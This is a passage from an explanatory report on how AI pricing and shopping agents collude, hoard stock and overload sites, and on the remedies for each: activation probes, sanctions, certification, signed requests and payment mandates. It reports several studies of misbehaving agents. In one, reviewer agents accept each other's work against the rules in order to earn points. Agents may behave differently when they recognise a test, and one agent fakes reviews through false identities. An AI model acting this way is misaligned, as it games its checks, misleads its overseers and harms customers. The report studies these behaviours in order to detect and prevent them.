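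Lee and Park recommend checking actual prices as well, although an unusual market-wide price may not show which agent caused it. They also suggest asking an agent how it would respond to hypothetical moves by a rival, but note that the agent might change its answers if it recognised the test.

### Looking inside the model

An agent's internal activity might reveal collusion even when its words are unreliable. A probe is a small program that learns to classify a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), researchers recorded activations from the middle layers of four open models at the end of each agent's public messages. They labelled each recording "honest" or "colluder" and trained a probe to distinguish the two.

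*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026) says such results can look better than they are. An agent told to collude has a different prompt from an honest one, so a probe may detect the instruction rather than the agent's decision to follow it. The researchers therefore added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. They also scored every attempt at collusion before the agents voted, whether or not it later succeeded.

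They then trained a collusive goal into the model and left collusion out of the prompts. The probes still identified these agents, even from messages written before the agents had said anything suspicious in public. The probes must therefore detect more than the wording of a prompt.

But these agents had a deliberate goal to collude, from a prompt or from training. Two pricing agents that drift towards high prices after being told to maximise profit may have no comparable internal state for a probe to detect. Training examples for such a probe would also be hard to label, because researchers disagree about which high prices count as collusion. And a shop that rents a commercial model usually can't see the model's activations, so the developer would have to run the probe.

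### Telling agents not to collude

The simplest remedy for collusion is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority already recommends this, but experimental results are mixed.

In the DeepSeek experiments with steering, two agents told only to maximise profit charged an average of $1.67. When they were also told to avoid collusion, the average price rose to $1.90. The collusion index fell from 0.44 to 0.19, but only because the agents priced so badly that they lost sales, which left both sellers and customers worse off. Such instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, so they may have confused the small DeepSeek model.

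Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave larger models a written ban on collusion and market division. They ran six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15 times each. The share of runs that ended in severe market division was 50% without the ban and 44% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more on average with the ban than without it.

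### Public rules with sanctions

The same researchers then added enforcement. When their screen raised an alarm, another program applied penalties from a published list. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension from the market. A firm could reduce its penalties by returning to competitive behaviour. Every round, each agent read a notice with its current status, the behaviour under observation and the likely penalty.

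The researchers expected this to work if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion

For example, a headphone seller gains $225 a day by charging the monopoly price. If an authority has a 10% chance of catching it on any day, the penalty must be at least $2,250 to remove the gain. This applies to any agent that seeks profit, even if it gives no weight to the rule itself.

Severe market division fell to 5.6% of runs, and collusion fell in all six pairings. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions over 90 runs. Many agents therefore broke the rules before complying, or kept breaking them despite the fines.

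This is the clearest evidence so far that enforcement works better than a ban alone, but customers may have gained less than the figures suggest. The study measured collusion by how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, and the screen used the same two measures to decide whom to fine. An agent could therefore avoid fines by making more of both products without lowering prices much. The firms' combined profit fell by 16%, but the researchers attribute this partly to the fines, so the drop does not show how much customers saved.

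In the DeepSeek price experiments, the researchers tested a looser form of enforcement, in which another copy of the model acted as a "warden" and decided what fines to impose. The collusion index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. It isn't clear why this worked less well, because the market and the models were also different, but one possible reason is that the warden had no fixed scale of penalties that the sellers could learn.

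### Damages and an extra competitor

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies in the market that Fish and colleagues used. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers received either the profit prompt or the volume prompt from the original experiment. Garra ran each combination seven times and averaged prices over the last 50 of 300 periods.

| Remedy | Price with profit prompt | Price with volume prompt | Competitive price |
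|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Extra seller with random prices | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 |

Under "expected damages", the simulation reduced a seller's profit according to how much it had overcharged and how likely an authority was to notice, which increased with the average price. Nobody told the agents about the formula, and a search of their notes found no clear sign that they had recognised a penalty. They found only that high prices were less profitable. With the profit prompt, the deduction in the final periods averaged less than 5% of profit, so a fairly small penalty was enough to keep prices near the competitive level.

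A real authority would find this harder to copy. To calculate the overcharge, it would have to know the competitive price, which is usually what the two sides in a cartel case disagree about. If it estimated this price too low, it would penalise sellers for passing on higher costs, as in the earlier example.

Adding a seller had the largest effect, even though the new seller didn't try to undercut anyone and set its prices at random around the old competitive price of $1.47. Some of the effect is ordinary competition, because a third seller takes customers from the other two. But both language-model sellers ended up charging less than the new competitive price of $1.38, so they may have overreacted to a rival they couldn't predict. Garra points out that an authority would have to bring a real competitor into the market, which is a much bigger step than monitoring or fining existing sellers.

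The study is too small to establish the exact ranking, with only one model and seven runs per combination. But in both this study and that of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, remedies that changed what the sellers earned had more effect than words alone.

### Collusion that outlasts its cause

In October, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether an authority could stop collusion by removing the reward or replacing one of the agents. The agents in the test checked each other's work and did not set prices.

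In each episode, two agents examined computer code for bugs and then accepted or rejected each other's findings. The agents were allowed to accept only after seeing the other's complete log. The logs were always too long for the messages they could send, so they were required to reject. But they earned points for judging each other's work correctly, and they could usually earn them by accepting. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. After a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued from there under different conditions.

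The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards, based on 15 histories for each model.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that the reward has ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ended and one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
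| Reward ended and both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent stopped collusion when there was no reward, because the newcomer never accepted, but the remaining agent still accepted 56–99% of the time. For two of the three models, when the reward continued, pairs with one replaced agent resumed colluding more often than entirely new pairs began to. When the newcomer used a different model, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Q-learning sellers, by contrast, mostly lost their high prices when paired with a new partner.

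The agents' memory of earlier episodes sustained the collusion. Erasing all of it ended collusion in every history. But when Cahyono deleted only the past messages, the private notes or the reasons given for each decision, collusion continued in eight of nine cases. An operator that cleared an agent's notes but kept its chat history might therefore do little to stop collusion.

The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Once the agents could send complete logs, they read them and rejected almost all of the faulty work Cahyono had planted, without needing a monitor. Cahyono considers the original behaviour a reasonable response to an impossible rule, and thinks the problem is that it continued after the reward had ended and with a new partner. This collusion was therefore rather mild, and agents might give up a more clearly harmful scheme more readily.

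Cahyono also tried a market with competing sellers and an auction, but neither gave a usable test. The experiment needs new agents that behave properly by default, so that any remaining misconduct must come from memory, but new pricing agents did not price competitively by default. Erasing a pricing agent's memory might also not lower prices for long, because in many earlier experiments agents with no history reached high prices by themselves.

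### The case for certification

An authority could also require agents to pass a test before they make market decisions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues for this because neither a firm's instructions nor an agent's reasoning reliably reveals collusion. An agent may collude even if the firm asked only for profit or told it not to collude. The evidence therefore has to come from the agent's behaviour, and the paper would make firms responsible for showing that their agents compete.

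The proposal sets out what a full test should include but does not design one. The test markets should stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train models to pass them. Each agent should face copies of itself and rivals known to collude or to compete. Testers should measure actual prices and profits and require sensible pricing. Otherwise, an agent that charged far too much and lost its customers could pass because it made no extra profit. The certificate would apply to a fixed set of instructions, and any change to these or to the model would cancel it.

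The researchers also report that a certified agent could be made to compete. Steering their small DeepSeek model away from collusion brought its price to $1.49, close to the competitive $1.47, and similar steering worked in markets with three sellers and with larger models from another family. But steering can also push a model toward collusion, so a firm that could remove the steering after certification could also reverse it.

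### Objections to certification

One objection is that the evidence comes from simple markets. The researchers reply that real markets have stable competitors and predictable demand, which make collusion easier. This reply is only partly convincing, because real sellers also differ in patience, information and software, which Keppo and colleagues found often weakens collusion.

Another objection is that the law lets human managers match a rival's price without an agreement, so a stricter rule for software would be unfair. According to the researchers, the law tolerates this partly because people find it hard to keep prices high without talking. If agents can reliably keep prices high that way, this reason no longer applies. A firm could still object that its agent had only responded sensibly to public prices.

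Critics may also prefer to let firms use agents freely and investigate problems afterwards. The researchers answer that agents can keep prices high without leaving evidence of coordination. That is a good reason not to rely on agents' messages or reasoning, but a regret audit doesn't need them. It can use the records of an agent that is already setting prices, provided the auditor has enough data and a good estimate of the seller's costs.

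The cost of certification depends on how much each certificate covers. A certificate for a whole model would be cheap for each shop, but it might not reliably predict how a particular shop's agent behaves, because Fish and colleagues moved prices substantially by changing a few lines of instructions. A certificate for one product and one set of instructions would be more reliable, but the shop would need a new one whenever it edited the instructions or the developer updated the model. Large retailers could afford this more easily than small ones, so certification could itself reduce competition.

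An agent may also behave differently if it recognises the test. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest using probes to estimate whether the model represents its situation as a test, then steering it away from that belief. Cahyono's results suggest that an agent tested with an empty memory could also act differently after months of dealing with the same rivals. An authority could check for both problems by comparing a certified agent's prices in the test with its sales records after deployment.

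## Detecting exploitation, hoarding and overload

Exploitation, hoarding and overload show up in records of what individual buyers paid, what happened to each booking or basket, and how many requests a site received. Shops, payment companies and agent developers hold most of these records. Honest customers also produce many of the same patterns.

### Comparing what buyers paid

People may not notice when their agent gets them a worse deal, as in *Project Deal*, but comparing what many buyers paid can reveal it.

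Suppose a seller's agent haggles over identical headphones. Shoppers who use agent A pay $60 on average, and those who use agent B pay $62. Prices within each group have a standard deviation of $8. If an auditor picked one purchase from each group at random, B's customer would have paid more only about 57% of the time. The auditor would need to compare many purchases to see the average gap clearly.

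| Purchases with each agent | Margin of error on the $2 gap (95%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | ± $7.00 |
| 100 | ± $2.20 |
| 1,000 | ± $0.70 |

With 1,000 purchases each, chance no longer plausibly explains the gap, and B's customers have together paid about $2,000 more. A gap like this lasting several weeks would be a reasonable trigger for an alarm.

A difference between the average prices paid by two agents' users could be innocent. Suppose a shop charges everyone $60 on weekdays and $70 at weekends. If 80% of agent A's users and 60% of agent B's users buy on weekdays, their average prices are $62 and $64, even though neither agent got a worse price than the other on the same day. An auditor should compare purchases of the same product on the same day, with the same delivery and return terms.

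No single company is sure to have the necessary records. The shop knows what each customer paid but often not which agent placed the order. An agent's developer may know what its own users paid but not what a rival's users paid. A card network sees payments from both groups but usually not the items they bought. A marketplace that records both the items and the agents could make the comparison most easily, but it may profit from the overcharging.

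### Test purchases

An auditor can use test purchases to rule out differences between customers. The auditor sends agents A and B to the same seller with identical instructions and tosses a coin to decide which goes first. If B still pays more after many tests, the cause must be the agent or the way the seller treats it.

An auditor can find out which weakness is costing an agent money by randomly varying one feature of the offers. Suppose two listings offer the same headphones on the same terms for $60 and $63. If the agent buys the more expensive pair in 40% of tests when it is listed first and in 10% when it is listed second, the order explains the difference. The auditor can test wording the same way, for example by adding "selling fast" to a randomly chosen listing.

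Kireyev's hotel-choice tests and the experiments by Buecheler and colleagues used versions of this method in the laboratory. An auditor can't rearrange a real shop's pages, but it could use a program to reorder each page before the agent reads it. The test would show only that the agent has a weakness. To show that a seller is exploiting it, the auditor needs real sales records, partly because a seller that recognised a test purchase could quote a better price.

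### Holds that never become purchases

A shop that reserves items in baskets can calculate what share of holds end in a purchase, how long each hold lasts, and how many holds belong to the same account. In an ordinary sale of 300 pairs of headphones, it might record 450 holds, two-thirds of which end in a purchase. If a program renews ten-minute holds on all 300 pairs for an hour, the shop records 1,800 holds and almost no purchases.

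How long items are held matters as well as the number of holds. An agent that holds 20 pairs for ten minutes and buys none keeps them from other shoppers for 200 pair-minutes, compared with half a pair-minute for a person who drops one pair after 30 seconds. A sensible alarm would combine a low purchase rate, a high total holding time and customers being turned away, since abandoned baskets do little harm when stock is plentiful.

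Honest comparison shopping can set off the same alarm. DataDome's *How “Buy For Me” AI Agents Are Locking Up Inventory* describes a hypothetical agent that puts a newly released product in baskets at several shops while its user considers delivery terms. At first, this looks like a reseller holding stock until a buyer turns up. A broken payment page would also produce many holds and few sales, so a shop should check for faults before blaming customers.

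### One party with many accounts

Suppose the headphone shop allows two pairs per customer. One agent with 150 accounts can hold all 300 pairs without breaking the limit. Each account holds less than 1% of the stock, so a check for concentration would miss this. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many different customers.

Banning the accounts has little lasting effect because the same person can open more, as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic survey of agent markets. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is about 88 agents per person. Running many agents is not an attack in itself, but it makes the number of accounts a poor guide to the number of people.

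False identities can also help a dishonest seller. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers several identities and uses them to report good experiences with another of its identities. A buyer's agent that checks the seller's reputation then finds what looks like praise from independent customers. The reputation systems that might protect buyers from exaggerated claims therefore also depend on knowing which identities belong to the same agent.

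Sites can look for accounts that share a card, an address or unusual timing, but families and offices share these too. Shopping agents make the problem harder, because copies of one product may run on the same company's servers and behave alike even when they work for unrelated people.

A stronger remedy is proof of personhood, which gives each human at most one basic credential and ties all of that person's agents to it. The World Foundation, for example, scans people's irises to check that they have not registered before. Shahidi and colleagues argue that such systems can prevent Sybil attacks while preserving privacy, but only with mass adoption and large changes to existing systems. Honest users would have to enrol before they could shop, and a ticket tout could still pay people to lend their credentials.

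### Many requests, few sales

The simplest sign of overload is a high number of requests to a site per completed transaction. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the number was about 20,500. Both the site and any security company that filters its traffic can find this number in their logs.

Choosing a threshold that separates attackers from customers is difficult. DataDome puts a typical visit at 5 to 15 pages for a person, 50 to more than 500 for a shopping agent, and hundreds to thousands for a malicious bot. A limit of 300 pages would therefore stop some legitimate agents and let some malicious bots through. A user may also want an agent to check a price every hour for a month before buying, which takes about 720 requests for one sale.

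Synchronised bursts are another warning sign. If 50,000 agents each check a price once at random times over an hour, the site receives about 14 requests a second. If they all check in the ten seconds after nine o'clock, it receives 5,000 a second. A popular sale can cause a similar surge without any attack. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, counted nearly 4 million agent requests to its US commerce customers on Black Friday 2025. That averages about 46 a second across all those sites, but the rate could have been much higher for short periods.

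A rising share of refused requests shows that the site is already failing. Refusals can also add to the load when the requests are retried. Suppose a server can answer 500 requests a second and receives 800 new ones each second. If every refused request is sent again a second later, the load rises from 800 requests to 1,100 after one second and 1,400 after two.

An internal fault can start the same spiral. If a database breaks, refusals rise first, and agents' retries then add traffic. An investigator who looked only at the peak would blame the agents, so the order of events in the log matters. GitHub's incident reports show how often something other than traffic triggers a failure.

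### Telling agents from people and impostors

Most programs that visit a website send a short label that identifies them, but any program can copy another's label. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) counted 16.4 million requests early in the year that falsely claimed to come from Meta's training crawler, and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT's page-fetching agent. But even PerplexityBot, the label with the highest rate of impersonation, was false in only about 2.4% of the requests that used it.

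DataDome also sent requests with false labels to about 700,000 of the world's most visited websites, and most returned the page normally. Sites therefore rarely block impostors on the first request, but the false labels may not be why the requests succeeded, since many sites show their public pages to anyone.

Sites can also check the network address a request came from, but agents often run on rented cloud servers whose addresses pass from one customer to another. Sites can use fingerprinting to check for browser details and behaviour patterns that suggest a program. This can detect agents that conceal what they are, but it can also misclassify unusual human visitors as agents.

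### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth, a protocol that Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, replaces the label with a digital signature. The agent's developer creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a fixed web address. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign the name of the site it is visiting, an expiry time and the address of the public key. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor who copies the developer's name still can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

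Meunier and Major (2026) explain in the draft standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent can also abandon one address and start again under another. The protocol therefore helps a site recognise agents that identify themselves consistently, but does little to keep out an agent with a bad record. A site could give new identities stricter limits, but these would also restrict honest newcomers.

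Stolen keys are a further weakness. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that a developer can't revoke a key directly. The developer can only delete the key from their published list and wait for each site to refresh its stored copy of the list.

Several AI companies had begun signing their agents' requests by 2026, but many requests were still unsigned. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google calls its signatures experimental, signs only some requests and tells sites to keep their older checks. Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026) reports that a DataDome researcher saw signed requests from Muse starting around October 12. These were still relatively few at the end of October, so sites had to keep using fingerprinting.

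A website also can't use a company's signature to tell that company's users apart. If a shop limits Muse to 1,000 requests a minute, one person whose agent sends 900 of them leaves 100 for all other Muse users. Amazon's service for running agents has the same problem because it signs browser traffic with its own key. Separate keys for its customers are planned but not yet available.

### Payment credentials

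Payment companies add information about the customer. Developers joining Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, submit their agent for vetting and receive a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. When the agent visits a shop, it signs a message stating that it is there to look at or buy a product, along with payment details and data that help the shop recognise the customer. The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth, as does Mastercard's Agent Pay.

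Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what the user allowed in a signed "mandate", such as permission to buy one pair of headphones for up to $70. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, Google contributed the protocol in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards, and released a version that covers purchases made while the user is absent.

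Checking the payment against the mandate's $70 limit would prove that the agent exceeded its authority if it paid $90, but would miss the exploitation if it paid $68 for headphones that other shoppers buy for $40. A seller that could read the limit might charge more because of it. Reid and colleagues recommend cryptographic methods that let an agent prove a claim, such as having enough money, without revealing the amount.

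Identifying agents has a similar drawback, because a seller that knows which agent a buyer is using can charge more if that agent bargains badly. Shahidi and colleagues note that anonymity can protect a buyer, as it did when Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World without revealing its name. A shop may therefore need to know that an agent represents a real, distinct customer without learning which AI product the customer is using.

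By October 2026, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months (PYMNTS, *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce*, 2026). In November it released a new version of its wallet for agents (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026). Neither fact shows how many purchases carry a credential. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, warned that companies could end up with incompatible systems. In September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International started work on common rules for recognising agents (The Straits Times, *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*, 2026).

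### Limits and what they cost

A site operator who detects hoarding or overload can restrict what agents do or charge more for it. Reid and colleagues recommend quotas, pricing, delays and circuit breakers for markets with many agents, but do not test any of them.

| Limit | Cost to honest users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quota on requests or holds | Large families and heavy users run out | Long used for people; ticket brokers evaded it with false accounts |
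| Small charge per request | Comparing prices costs money | Cloudflare began a private trial for crawlers in July 2025; the case for shopping agents is theoretical |
| Deposit on a booking | Money tied up, and lost if plans change | Common for human customers; absent from the agent experiments described earlier |
| Transaction delay | Slower purchases and missed offers | Only proposed for agent markets |
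| Circuit breaker | Everyone has to wait | Used on financial exchanges; only proposed for agent markets |

Quotas have to bind everyone. Reid and colleagues argue that if one company tells its agents to hold back, less restrained rivals will take more. They cite research on fisheries and similar commons, which people have sustained with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with each offence. That research concerns communities whose members could identify each other, which a Sybil attack prevents.

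Charges and deposits work even when the site can't tell who is behind an account. At a tenth of a cent per request, an agent that reads 200 pages before buying headphones adds 20 cents to the price. A group of agents that sends 2.4 million requests, as in the job-queue experiment, pays $2,400. Shahidi and colleagues justify such charges by arguing that users should pay for the costs they impose on others. But a charge that is too high would discourage the comparison shopping that keeps prices down.

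A deposit has a similar effect on holds. Suppose the shop takes $5 for each ten-minute hold, counts it towards the price if the customer buys and keeps it otherwise. Holding all 300 pairs for an hour would cost $9,000, however many accounts the agent used. A customer who bought the shoes would pay nothing extra, but an honest customer who changed their mind would lose $5. If the shop refunded every deposit on request, people short of cash would still have money tied up, while a well-funded hoarder could continue almost for free.

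A delay between an agent's decision and its purchase gives people time to step in. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to the $10,000 it had intended while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price that is too high. A cooling-off period would let the company cancel. But free cancellation would also let agents hold goods without paying for them. An agent could buy from four shops and cancel three of the orders.

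Delays can spread out a burst only if they differ between agents. If 50,000 agents all wait exactly an hour, they arrive together an hour later. If each waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the site receives about 83 requests a second.

A circuit breaker slows or stops activity once it passes a threshold. Prices began to recover after the five-second halt in the Flash Crash, but a single event can't show what would have happened without the halt. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with lower request limits and pausing the whole system only as a last resort. They would keep the thresholds secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But secrecy makes it harder for honest users to avoid a pause, and a rival could still try to trigger one to stop a competitor's sale.

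### Records split between companies

Even a clear alarm may not show who caused the harm. Suppose an agent holds headphones at five shops and buys from one. Each of the other four sees a single abandoned basket. The developer may have a record of all five holds, and the user knows what the agent was told to do. None of the shops can tell from its own log whether the hold came from a careful shopper or a larger hoarding scheme.

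Payment records fill only part of this gap. A signed mandate documents a purchase, but an abandoned hold or a refused request never reaches the payment stage.

Reid and colleagues propose joining the records through a shared system that would link every agent to a verifiable principal. Each organisation would sign the log of its own agents' actions, and the system would reveal any later change to a log. An organisation that signed a false entry could not later deny having submitted it, although the signature would not prove that the entry was true. Someone would also have to monitor the combined data, because each company may be unable to see a pattern spread across many of them.

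Such a system could create a new problem if competing shops could read it, because current prices, sales and stock levels are the kind of confidential information that the Justice Department accused landlords of sharing through RealPage. An independent auditor could hold the detailed records and give the shops only alarms or old, combined figures. A marketplace could require its sellers to participate, but on the open web no organisation has the authority to require this of every shop and agent developer.
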